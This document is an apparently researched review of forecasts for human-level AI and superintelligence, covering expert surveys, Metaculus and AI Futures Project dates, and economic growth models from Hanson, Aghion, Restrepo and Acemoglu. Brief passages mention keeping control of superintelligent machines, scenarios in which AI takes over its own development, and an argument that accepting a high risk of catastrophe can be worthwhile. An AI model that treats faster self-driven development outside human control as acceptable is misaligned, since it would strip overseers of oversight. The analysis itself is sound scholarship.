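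The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching human level, and a 75% chance that they would within 30 years. The most cited authors gave lower chances, 5% and 50%.

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, later ran his own poll in answer to Bostrom. BioEdge (2025) reports that 92% of his respondents put superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon, including about 25% who thought it would never happen. His poll and the earlier survey conflict less than they appear to, because Etzioni asked about superintelligence and the famous date of 2040 is for human-level machines. The most cited authors in the earlier survey gave even odds of human-level machines by 2050, then even odds of superintelligence within another 30 years. Someone with those views would expect superintelligence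 in about 2080 and could have agreed with Etzioni's 92%.

### *Superintelligence* and later

Bostrom used the combined medians as his main evidence on timing in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought the experts were too confident that human-level AI would arrive by the later dates, and that the chance of not having it by 2075, or even by 2100, was higher than 10%. He concluded from the surveys only that human-level AI had a fair chance of arriving by the middle of the century, and some chance of arriving much sooner or much later.

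The book relies much less on hardware trends than his 1998 paper did. Most of it is about what would happen once a machine reached human level and how people could keep control of it, so it doesn't need a date. Bostrom wrote in the preface that his argument did not require a breakthrough to be near. He also described several routes to superintelligence, including brain emulation and the biological enhancement of people, none of which depends on fast chips alone. He still made some computing estimates, partly to show the limits of hardware. He estimated, for instance, that rerunning the evolution of intelligence on a computer would remain out of reach even after another century of Moore's law. The change of emphasis was sensible, because faster hardware alone had not produced human-level AI.

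In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when people ought to build superintelligence, not when they will be able to. He counts only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. In his models, a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and moving quickly is often best. His argument is compatible with expecting superintelligence in 2030 or in 2070.

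### Four surveys by AI Impacts

AI Impacts has run similar, larger surveys of researchers who publish in the leading AI conferences and journals. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions are nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022, so the changes between surveys are informative even if no single date is reliable. High-level machine intelligence is defined more strictly here than in Müller and Bostrom's survey, since machines must be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table shows the dates by which the respondents, taken together, gave a 50% chance of this, and of machines being able to take over every occupation.

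| Survey | Researchers | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2116 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The numbers of researchers come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the dates for tasks come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site. The 2016 date for occupations is only roughly comparable with the other dates because it is simply the median answer, 100 years, in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

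The forecast date for tasks hardly moved in six years, then came forward by 12 years between two surveys a year apart. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two surveys, which is the obvious explanation, though the surveys can't prove it. The latest date, 2042, is close to the 2040 of Müller and Bostrom's survey, but it is more striking because a machine that outperforms everyone at every task for less money is a much harder target than one that does most jobs as well as a typical person.

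AI Impacts published the newest answers in September 2026 but collected them in December 2024, before most of the progress described in the previous section. It invited 19,874 people, and about 10% replied. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws on. These researchers see the newest systems first, though they also have reasons to be optimistic about them.

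The last two columns of the table are hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in the 2024 survey it is 56 years later. AI Impacts does not know why, though differences in definition and wording probably explain part of the gap. Perhaps "task" makes people think of something a machine could be tested on, while "occupation" makes them think of a nurse or a judge and the reasons for wanting a human in that job.

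A small change of wording moved the answer by more than the 19 years that opinion has shifted since 2016, so it would be a mistake to quote either 2042 or 2098 as the date AI researchers expect.

### Forecasts of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly polls a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May. It defines AGI as a system on the market that meets two conditions:

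- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

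These dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. If we treat the median expert as a single forecaster, the overall chance is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, by 2050 and 0.8 × 75%, or 60%, by 2065. It reaches 50% in about 2057, seven years later than the date people usually quote.

The panel was also forecasting how its own members would later vote. Such a forecast need not equal the probability of the event, since a system might meet the definition for years before most of them agreed that it did. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe an error in how the Institute had presented an earlier question of this type, about scenarios for AI progress, and the Institute revised its report.

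In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Weakly general AI means a single system that can pass a set of tests, including a Turing test, a mathematics exam and an old video game. The second forecast also requires a robot that can assemble a model car.

The shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a research group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development in 2027. The group has changed its dates several times since. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) gives the new model's typical dates as May 2031 for an "automated coder" and July 2034 for superintelligence. An automated coder is an AI good enough at coding that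 the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

The forecast dates then moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their forecasts slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

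The large change came on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, where Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median for this milestone had been about 2030. The group also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

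| Forecast | What has to exist | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | No disruption of science | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AGI for non-physical work | AGI arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI for non-physical work | AGI arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
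| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | None | 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including a robot | None | 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work | No deliberate slowdown | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 |

### The evidence for 2027

The group's main new evidence was a METR report of 5 November. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that AI progress there was running at about twice its historical rate, though they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. The group calculated that this puts the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

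Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 model had a median of 2050, now works at METR. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. But according to the article, outsiders can't judge the report properly because Anthropic removed the most important evidence before publication, saying it could help competitors, and because METR depends on the company's cooperation for access. Cotra thinks the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

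METR's use of well-specified tests to measure the pace may matter more than the missing data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such tests favour tasks a program can mark as passed or failed, and so overstate what AI can do in real research. He uses data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend. He had little comparable data from Anthropic, so he and the optimists are partly relying on evidence from different companies.

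Naam's evidence is more relevant to the forecasts, since a superhuman researcher has to do research and not just pass tests. But four months of data from one company can't rule out a later acceleration. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a position in between. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He adds that when growth is exponential, a small error in estimating its acceleration can move the predicted date a long way.

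### Definitions or pace?

Some of the spread in the table comes from differing definitions. A poll of 103 researchers in October 2026 defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought such a system already existed and another 44% expected one within five years. The Institute's definition is stricter, since it excludes a system that is good at most occupations but poor at a few. The poll is small, but it suggests how far a looser definition can bring the date forward.

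Definitions can't explain the largest gap, though. The Institute's AGI and the AI Futures Project's white-collar AI are nearly the same, and the white-collar AI is if anything harder to build, because it has to outperform top experts. Yet the AI Futures Project gives it roughly even odds before 2028, while the median expert's figures imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Requiring the panel to agree might add a few years, and the experts may have allowed for a deliberate slowdown. The remaining gap is well over a decade, and most of it must come from disagreement about how fast AI will progress.

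Experts disagree even when they answer the same question. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. A median of 2050 therefore doesn't show that some experts expect AGI much sooner and others have little idea when it will arrive.

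The pace of progress also affects how much the definition of human-level AI matters. The two Metaculus dates are four years apart. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, only about three years separate the automated coder from superintelligence, because each advance helps to produce the next. If forecasters expect that kind of feedback, their choice of definition doesn't change the date much. Without it, AI might take decades to match the last few human skills, and the date would depend heavily on the exact wording of the definition.

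### How accurate the experts have been

Early polls give little reason for confidence in expert forecasts. In the early 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom report that 17% said in 20 years and 19% said in 50, and both dates have passed. Opinion was more skeptical by 2006. At a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would.

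Recent forecasting errors have mostly been underestimates of progress. When the Institute's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best AI system could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR credited Claude Mythos Preview with 3.1 hours, so most of the progress expected by the end of the year had appeared in under three weeks. The Institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

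That is a good reason to distrust the experts' forecasts of benchmarks, but a weaker reason to change their date for AGI. If Naam is right, test scores can be well ahead of useful work, so an expert could underestimate the scores and still be right about the work. The AI Futures Project has also misjudged the pace of progress. In December 2025 it moved its forecasts to later dates, and progress then sped up in a way that Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance, according to thezvi. Its new forecast will be the first to be tested. It will be strong evidence against that forecast if the leading AI companies still need human researchers at the end of 2027 and nobody has deliberately slowed them down.

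## Economic models of human-level AI, 1998 to 2026

In standard growth models, an economy can use part of its output to build more machines but not more workers. With a limited number of people to run them, each added machine raises output by less than the one before. A machine that could do a person's job would remove that limit, because its owner could spend the profits on more artificial workers, whose output would pay for still more. For this reason, some economists think human-level AI could raise the growth rate for a long time, not just give output a large one-time increase.

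### Workers that a factory can make

The economist Robin Hanson (1998) put this idea into a formal model in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*. In the model, growth could easily become ten or more times faster, while wages could fall as fast as computer prices.

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a fuller version from 2001, distinguishes two uses of computers. Ordinary computers help people work, so they raise wages. Machine intelligence replaces people, and nobody builds it until computers are cheap enough for a machine worker to repay its cost. With steady growth, his model reduces to one formula:

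growth = (technology growth + people's share × population growth + computers' share × rate at which computers get cheaper) ÷ (1 − other capital's share − computers' share)

Hanson set each input's share, or weight in production, at 0.25 for human labour, 0.02 for ordinary computers and 0.5 for all other capital. He assumed that general technology improves by 1% a year, population grows by 1.5% and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous decline of 34.7% a year.

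- Without machine intelligence: (1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) ÷ 0.48 = 4.3% a year
- With machine intelligence: (1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) ÷ 0.23 = 45% a year

World output would double every 18 months instead of every 16 years if labour's weight of 0.25 moved from people to computers and nothing else changed. This shift raises the numerator of the growth rate fivefold, because computers get cheaper much faster than the population grows. It also halves the denominator, because investors can expand almost every input by reinvesting.

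Wages would fall with the price of computers, halving every two years, possibly below what a person needs to live on. People who owned a fixed fraction of all capital would still get rich. If customers insisted on human service in some jobs, so that people kept a weight of 0.05, wages would rise with output and the economy would double every 27 months.

Hanson called these assumptions conservative, but the result depends heavily on computer prices continuing to halve every two years. He also ignored how long things take to build and how fast they wear out. He mentioned a projection from past growth that the world economy would start doubling every year or two around 2025, which has not happened. The model itself remains untested because it gives no date for machine intelligence and nobody has yet built machines that can replace most labour.

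### When growth keeps accelerating

Hanson's economy grows quickly but at a steady rate. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) asked when the rate itself would keep rising. Suppose machines can do every task in producing goods. Output is then proportional to the stock of machines, and its growth rate is:

technology growth + (share of output saved × output per dollar of machines) − rate at which machines wear out

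Suppose a dollar of machines produces 33 cents of goods a year, people save a quarter of output, and 5% of machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows by about 3.3% a year. If better technology doubles the output per dollar of machines, the stock grows by 11.7% a year. Further improvements keep raising the growth rate without limit, though it is finite on any given date.

Automating research has a stronger effect. More machines produce more ideas, the ideas raise output, and the extra output pays for more machines. In the equations of Aghion and colleagues, output becomes infinite within a finite time. No real economy could produce infinite output, so the result is best read as growth that speeds up until something outside the model stops it.

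They also found that growth can explode without full automation. This could happen if machines did half the tasks in production and half in research, provided that new ideas raise output strongly enough and producers can easily substitute one task's output for another's. If the tasks depend heavily on one another, an explosion requires machines to do all of them.

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson considered the question in light of 10,000 years of economic history. Growth sped up for most of that time because higher output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children, and income per person in the leading economies has since grown at a steady rate for about 150 years. AI could restore the loop, because companies can turn output into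 more AI workers regardless of how many children families have.

Davidson defines explosive growth as 30% a year. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. At 30%, it would double every two to three years. History shows that growth can accelerate when every input grows with output. It is weaker evidence that growth will accelerate again, because that depends on whether AI can replace workers.

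### Russell's $13,500 trillion

In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell tried to put a single value on human-level AI. He imagined it giving everyone in the world a standard of living considered respectable in a rich country. This would require world output to grow about tenfold, from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year, an increase of $674 trillion.

To value a permanent stream of income, economists divide the yearly amount by a discount rate, which reflects how much less people value money they will receive later. At 5%, the calculation is:

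$674 trillion ÷ 0.05 ≈ $13,500 trillion

The number is large mainly because the calculation assumes that the gain arrives at once and lasts forever. If the gain arrived 30 years later, its value today would be about $3,100 trillion. The calculation also compares AI with a world that never grows, but at 3% annual growth, output would rise tenfold in 78 years without AI. At Davidson's 30%, it would take nine years. Much of AI's value on this account therefore comes from bringing the same gain forward by several decades. Most of the benefit would go to AI companies' customers and everyone else, so the figure is not an estimate of what those companies could earn.

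Russell assumed that AI would make the tenfold increase possible. Whether it would depends on what happens to the tasks AI can't do.

### The tasks that remain

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol noticed that industries with fast-rising productivity often shrink as a share of the economy. Food and manufactured goods get cheaper, so people spend a larger share of their income on services that are still slow to produce. Aghion and colleagues concluded that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on work that is essential and hard to improve.

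Their formula for this uses the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily buyers or producers can replace one thing with another. At an elasticity of one half, doubling the relative price of a task reduces its relative use by only about 30%. If machines do a fraction *a* of all tasks and people do the rest, output is:

Y = 1 ÷ (a²/K + (1 − a)²/L)

K is the number of machines and L the number of workers, and a machine does as much as a worker on any task it can do. With one worker and no automation, output is 1. If 90% of tasks are automated and the worker moves to the remaining 10%, output is about 92 with 1,000 machines and about 100 with a million. The thousandfold increase in machines adds only 8% because the worker's tasks now limit output.

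A hundredfold rise in output depends on two favourable assumptions: that all displaced workers can do the remaining jobs, and that tasks are fairly easy to substitute for one another. The table shows how much output can rise if machines do 90% of tasks and are unlimited in number.

| Elasticity between tasks | Displaced workers take up the remaining tasks | Displaced workers can't do them |
|---|---|---|
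| 0.5 | 100 times | 10 times |
| 0.2 | 18 times | 1.8 times |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 10 times | No change |

If the elasticity is 0.2 and workers can't retrain, automating 90% of the economy raises output by about 80%, as much as 20 years of ordinary growth at 3% a year. A hospital that has fully automated its paperwork but has no more surgeons than before may be in this position.

Gradual automation can leave growth unchanged. In one of Aghion and colleagues' simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Machines eventually do almost every task, yet growth settles at a steady rate and workers still receive about two thirds of income, because the few tasks left to them have become so valuable.

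Jones called such tasks "weak links" in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026). A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. He thinks faster growth is distinctly possible but expects weak links to slow the acceleration. He and Christopher Tonetti reached a similar conclusion that year with a model of task-by-task automation.

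William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, looked in economic data for signs that computers could easily replace other inputs. If they could, the owners of computers should be receiving a growing share of income, and productivity growth should be speeding up. In a study first circulated in 2015, he concluded that most of the signs were missing and that a singularity was not near. His findings are good evidence about the computers of the time but weaker evidence about machines that could do nearly all human work, since his data include no such machines.

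The remaining human task might be checking AI's work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of automating work is falling quickly, while the cost of verifying it depends on human time. They note that early AI products succeeded in chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can judge in seconds. Using AI to check AI is risky, in their view, because both may miss the same errors. Their argument is convincing for medicine or engineering, where a mistake may not show for years, but weaker where a proof checker or a software test can verify the result.

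Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued in a 2023 review of the arguments that explosive growth is possible, for three reasons: an AI workforce could grow with output, it could grow very quickly, and automating many tasks in a short time would itself cause a burst of growth. The last reason matters even if the bottleneck argument is right, because output could still grow explosively before reaching a high ceiling. The most favourable case in the table, a hundredfold rise in output, amounts to growth of 30% a year for almost 18 years.

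They also thought most of the objections they examined were unlikely to be decisive for AI that can broadly replace human labour. If AI can do the last 10% of tasks too, no human bottleneck remains. But they did not claim much confidence, and they counted regulation and physical bottlenecks among the open questions. The two sides disagree more about how many tasks humans will keep doing, and for how long, than about the formula.

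### Bottlenecks inside AI research

The AI Futures Project expects rapid progress once AI does its own research, and the same formula applies there. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. Two things would have to improve quickly enough:

- Capability, the share of research tasks AI can do. Without it, the human tasks become the bottleneck.
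- Efficiency, the amount of research AI does with a given amount of computation. Without it, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

For progress to become self-sustaining, capability and efficiency must each more than double whenever the total amount of research doubles, because new ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli estimates that with each doubling of research, capability doubles 3.45 times and efficiency 1.07 times, but the plausible range for each extends well below one. Progress became self-sustaining in 49% of his simulations. Most of the uncertainty that data could resolve is about efficiency, for which published estimates differ about tenfold. His model also leaves out the computation needed for training and experiments, either of which might slow progress further.

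Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a different threshold for self-sustaining AI progress. They calculate that each one-point rise in Epoch AI's index of capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents arrived, the gain per point has been about 9%, though it has been rising. On their rough estimate, AI progress is not yet self-sustaining but could become so.

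Even if it did, the wider economy might not keep pace. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving scores on AI research benchmarks, from the broad ones that most jobs require. An AI that is excellent at speeding up its own training could still be unable to run a building site.

### Human work priced in computation

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo assumes that AGI exists and that computing power keeps growing without limit, then works out what happens to output and wages. His model values a person's work by the amount of computation that could replace it, which links the model directly to estimates of the brain's computing power.

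He defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of useful work with some finite amount of computation. A job might still take so much computation that it's cheaper to leave it to people. He treats physical work the same way, by letting computers control machines and counting the energy along with the computation. If patients prefer a human therapist, he represents this preference as the large amount of extra computation needed to make up for the missing human touch.

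Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Output can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, unless that work becomes infinitely valuable. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. He suggests the arts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

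In his model, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. This happens because computing power keeps growing and the number of people doesn't, even though the principle of comparative advantage seems to imply that each side should specialise in what it does relatively best. If only people could produce energy, for example, the economy would have ever more of everything else and too little energy to use it, so moving some computing power into energy would be worthwhile.

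Once that has happened, one unit of computation can replace a known amount of human work anywhere in the bottlenecks. Restrepo calls a skill's value in computation its compute-equivalent units. This value is the amount of computation needed to replace a person with that skill on the task where doing so takes the most computation. If replacing a worker takes 2 units on one task and 10 on another, she should do the second task, which frees 10 units for use elsewhere, so her skill is worth 10 units.

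If all work is bottleneck work, total output is:

Y = A × (Q + the compute-equivalent units of all workers)

Q is the computing power of all machines, and A is the output from one unit of it. Supplementary work that people keep for themselves adds a limited amount of output. Before AGI, more computing power is of little use without more people to work with it. After AGI, the contributions of computing power and people add together, so output grows as fast as computing power.

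In an economy with A equal to 1, workers worth 10 units and machines worth 90, output is 100 and workers receive 10% of it. When the machines reach 990 units, output is 1,000. The workers still receive 10, which is now 1%. No employer will pay workers more than the price of the computation that could replace them. People in supplementary jobs earn less than that limit, because employers would automate their jobs if they had to pay more. Labour's share of income therefore tends to zero as machines are added.

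Restrepo also shows that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. They could set up a region without AI and earn their old wages there, so their work must be worth at least that much in an economy that uses everyone efficiently. Individual workers could still lose, and the argument fails if people need scarce resources, such as land, that the AI economy would also use. Restrepo acknowledges this, but thinks AI would help increase the supply of land and energy.

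That condition explains most of the difference from Hanson. An H100 bought for $25,000 and used constantly for five years costs about 57 cents an hour before electricity. If it could do the work of someone who earns $30 an hour, buyers would want as many as they could get. In Restrepo's model, each additional chip earns as much as the one before, so wages hold up. Hanson assumes that doubling every input less than doubles output. Additional machines then earn less and less, until they earn only what they cost to build, and human wages fall with them. The limit on wages would then depend heavily on the brain-compute estimate. It would be about 57 cents an hour if matching a brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and about $570 if it takes 10¹⁸.

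How automation proceeds depends on whether computing power or algorithms are scarce. If AI can already do a job but computing power is scarce, employers automate gradually and wages change smoothly. If computing power is plentiful but the algorithms are missing, a new program can replace the workers in an occupation as soon as it works. Workers whose last remaining task has just been automated then take a sudden pay cut.

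Restrepo extends the model to include automated science. Output then grows faster than computing power, because some computing power goes into discoveries that make the rest more productive. If computing power grows by 20% a year and new ideas get harder to find at a moderate rate, output might grow by 40%. He concludes that automating science need not cause a growth explosion, but this result depends on his assumption that computing power grows at a fixed rate. If companies spent a constant share of their growing output on chips, the loop that Aghion and colleagues described would return, and growth could accelerate.

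### People and machines in the same units

Restrepo puts the human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in one passage and at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ in another. Using the wider range, eight billion people are worth:

8 × 10⁹ × (10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸) = 8 × 10²⁴ to 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP/s

He estimates the total computing power of the world's machines at 10²¹. People therefore have between 8,000 and 8 million times as much computing power as machines. If somebody released AGI software tomorrow that needed as much computation as a brain, there would be far too few chips to run it widely, and nearly all the world's income from work and computing would still go to people.

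His figure for machines is out of date, however, because it comes from an estimate for early 2023. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at about 10²² FLOP/s. Epoch AI found that ordinary computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total would reach about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP/s in 2026, and Colossus 2, at 1.5 × 10²¹, would account for about 6% of it.

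The table shows how long machines would take to match everyone's brains from there. The slower rate, 50% a year, is roughly what better chips would provide without any increase in spending.

| FLOP/s per brain | All people compared with machines in 2026 | Years to match, growing 2.6-fold a year | Years to match, growing 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 3 times | 1 | 3 |
| 10¹⁵ | 300 times | 6 | 14 |
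| 10¹⁸ | 300,000 times | 13 | 31 |
| 10²¹ | 300 million times | 20 | 48 |

If the brain's computing power is within Restrepo's range and computing capacity keeps growing at its present rate, machines would match the combined computing power of all human brains between about 2032 and 2039. Labour's share of income would fall to 1% about five years later. The human total is too high, however, because it includes people who don't work and the hours when workers are not working. About 3.5 billion people have jobs, and at 2,000 hours a year each, they work a tenth of the hours that eight billion people live through. Counting only working hours brings the dates forward by two or three years.

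These assume that the software exists and that chips reach their rated speed, so they are not forecasts of when people will lose their jobs. They also substitute the brain's computation for what Restrepo's theory requires, the computation used by the best algorithm for each job. A brain-compute estimate is at most evidence that a certain amount of computation is enough.

For some work, the best algorithm already needs far less computation than the brain. Mistral Large 4 can write at the speed of speech with about a three-thousandth of the computation in Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. But a skill is worth the computation needed for the most demanding task it covers. A journalist's value would depend on the computation needed to persuade a source to talk or to judge whether a document is genuine, and nobody knows how much that is.

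### Objections to Restrepo's model

Neil Thompson and two colleagues discussed the chapter at the conference for which Restrepo wrote it. In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that computation can replace everything. People watch athletes because they are human, and a machine's victory would not mean the same, however much processing power it had. But they show that the economy could grow without limit even if AI did only some tasks, as long as doing more of those tasks alone kept raising output.

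Their objection to constant returns is more serious. Restrepo assumes that doubling workers and computing power doubles output, but the economy also needs minerals, space and energy. Restrepo's guarantee about total wages depends on constant returns, so a shortage of any of these inputs could invalidate it. As people get richer, they also shift their spending towards things such as healthcare, education and entertainment instead of simply wanting more of everything, and some want work that is satisfying in itself.

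Thompson and colleagues also think his comparison makes AGI look too good for workers. He compares full automation with an economy that has no AI, but workers already benefit from partial automation, and moving to full automation could leave them worse off. Wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job. If the owners of AI gained enough political power, they might not pay workers the market value of their work.

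Computing power may not keep growing, either. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year from 1994 to 2003, but by only 4% a year from 2015 to 2018. Progress in AI chips has slowed less, but much of the recent growth in computing power came from higher spending, which can't grow faster than the economy forever. Better algorithms can make up for some of the slowdown. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computation would have, compared with 45-fold from more efficient hardware.

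AI may also be too expensive even where it works. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of computer vision that found people would remain the cheaper choice for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. They also cite a best score of 16% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 as evidence that some abilities require enormous computation. That example is out of date, because GPT-6 Astra has since done far better on the test's successor, ARC-AGI-3. Their warning about cost is sound, but it needs current prices for each kind of work.

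Bara argues for the importance of physical work. Moravec had observed that perception and movement are much harder for computers than tasks people consider intellectual. Bara cites estimates of 10¹¹ to 10¹³ FLOP/s for language models and 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for robots that handle objects or navigate. He shows that if some essential physical job could never be automated, labour would keep a constant share of income. That share is one half when his formula gives thinking and physical work equal weight.

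Bara's figures don't establish that any job is impossible to automate. His range for robots is the same as Restrepo's range for a brain, so physical work would be more expensive to automate but not permanently impossible. If the cost is only high, labour's share eventually falls to zero in Bara's model too.

In his formula, abundant thinking is also a fairly good substitute for scarce physical work. With equal weights, output grows at about half the rate of computing power. If computing power kept growing at its present pace, output would grow about 60% a year, even with people still doing every physical job. This is hard to believe of an economy that has to build houses and move goods. If the elasticity of substitution were one half instead, output would soon reach a ceiling set by the number of people available for physical work, and would rise further only as robots took over more of that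 work.

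## Forecasts of what AI will add to GDP, 2023 to 2026

Hanson, Restrepo and others worked out what would happen to growth if machines could replace people. Forecasters at banks, official bodies and universities usually estimate how much AI tools will add over the next decade to gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything an economy produces in a year. Most expect AI to add between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. One extra point would raise a growth rate of 2% to 3%.

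### Acemoglu's calculation

Most of these forecasters use a method that Haskel and Corrado, two economists who study investment in software and ideas, call "task accounting". It relies on a result called Hulten's theorem. Suppose bookkeeping makes up 2% of an economy's costs and a new tool makes it a quarter cheaper. The economy can then produce the same output with 0.5% fewer resources, so total factor productivity (TFP), or output per combined unit of labour and capital, rises by about 0.5%. To apply this to AI, forecasters multiply four numbers:

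gain in TFP = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × labour cost saved × labour's share of total cost

The last number is there because AI saves wages, not the cost of buildings and machines. Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper he first circulated in 2024, calculated the gain over ten years:

19.9% × 23% × 27% × 57% ≈ 0.7%

That is about 0.07 percentage points a year. Each input came from an earlier study or estimate:

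- 19.9% is the share of the US economy's tasks that language models could speed up considerably, according to researchers at OpenAI and two other institutions.
- 23% is the share of computer vision tasks that US firms would find it worth automating at the prices of the time.
- 27% is the average gain in two experiments, one with customer service staff (14%) and one with professional writing (40%).
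- 57% is labour's share of the value produced, adjusted for the kinds of work exposed to AI.

Acemoglu thought even 0.7% might be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn. In other work, the right decision depends on many details of the situation, and he lowered his estimate to 0.53% to account for this. GDP would rise somewhat more than TFP, since firms invest more when they become more productive. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his estimate for GDP as 1.1 to 1.6% over the decade.

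The method is reasonable for small savings on a known set of tasks. The weakest input is the 23%, which comes from computer vision rather than language models and assumes that AI will get no cheaper in ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on LessWrong, also objects that Acemoglu claims to estimate AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important ways AI could affect it.

### The same formula with other inputs

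Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, replied with the same formula and different studies. They took an exposure of 60% from research that looked at the abilities each job requires instead of its separate tasks. They also allowed for cheaper computing. If costs fall by 22% a year, about half of the exposed tasks become worth automating within ten years, and if costs halve every year, about 80% do. For cost savings, they added an experiment with programmers (56%) and used the customer service gain after several months (25%) instead of the first month's 14%. The three experiments average 40%:

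60% × 50% × 40% × 57% ≈ 6.8%

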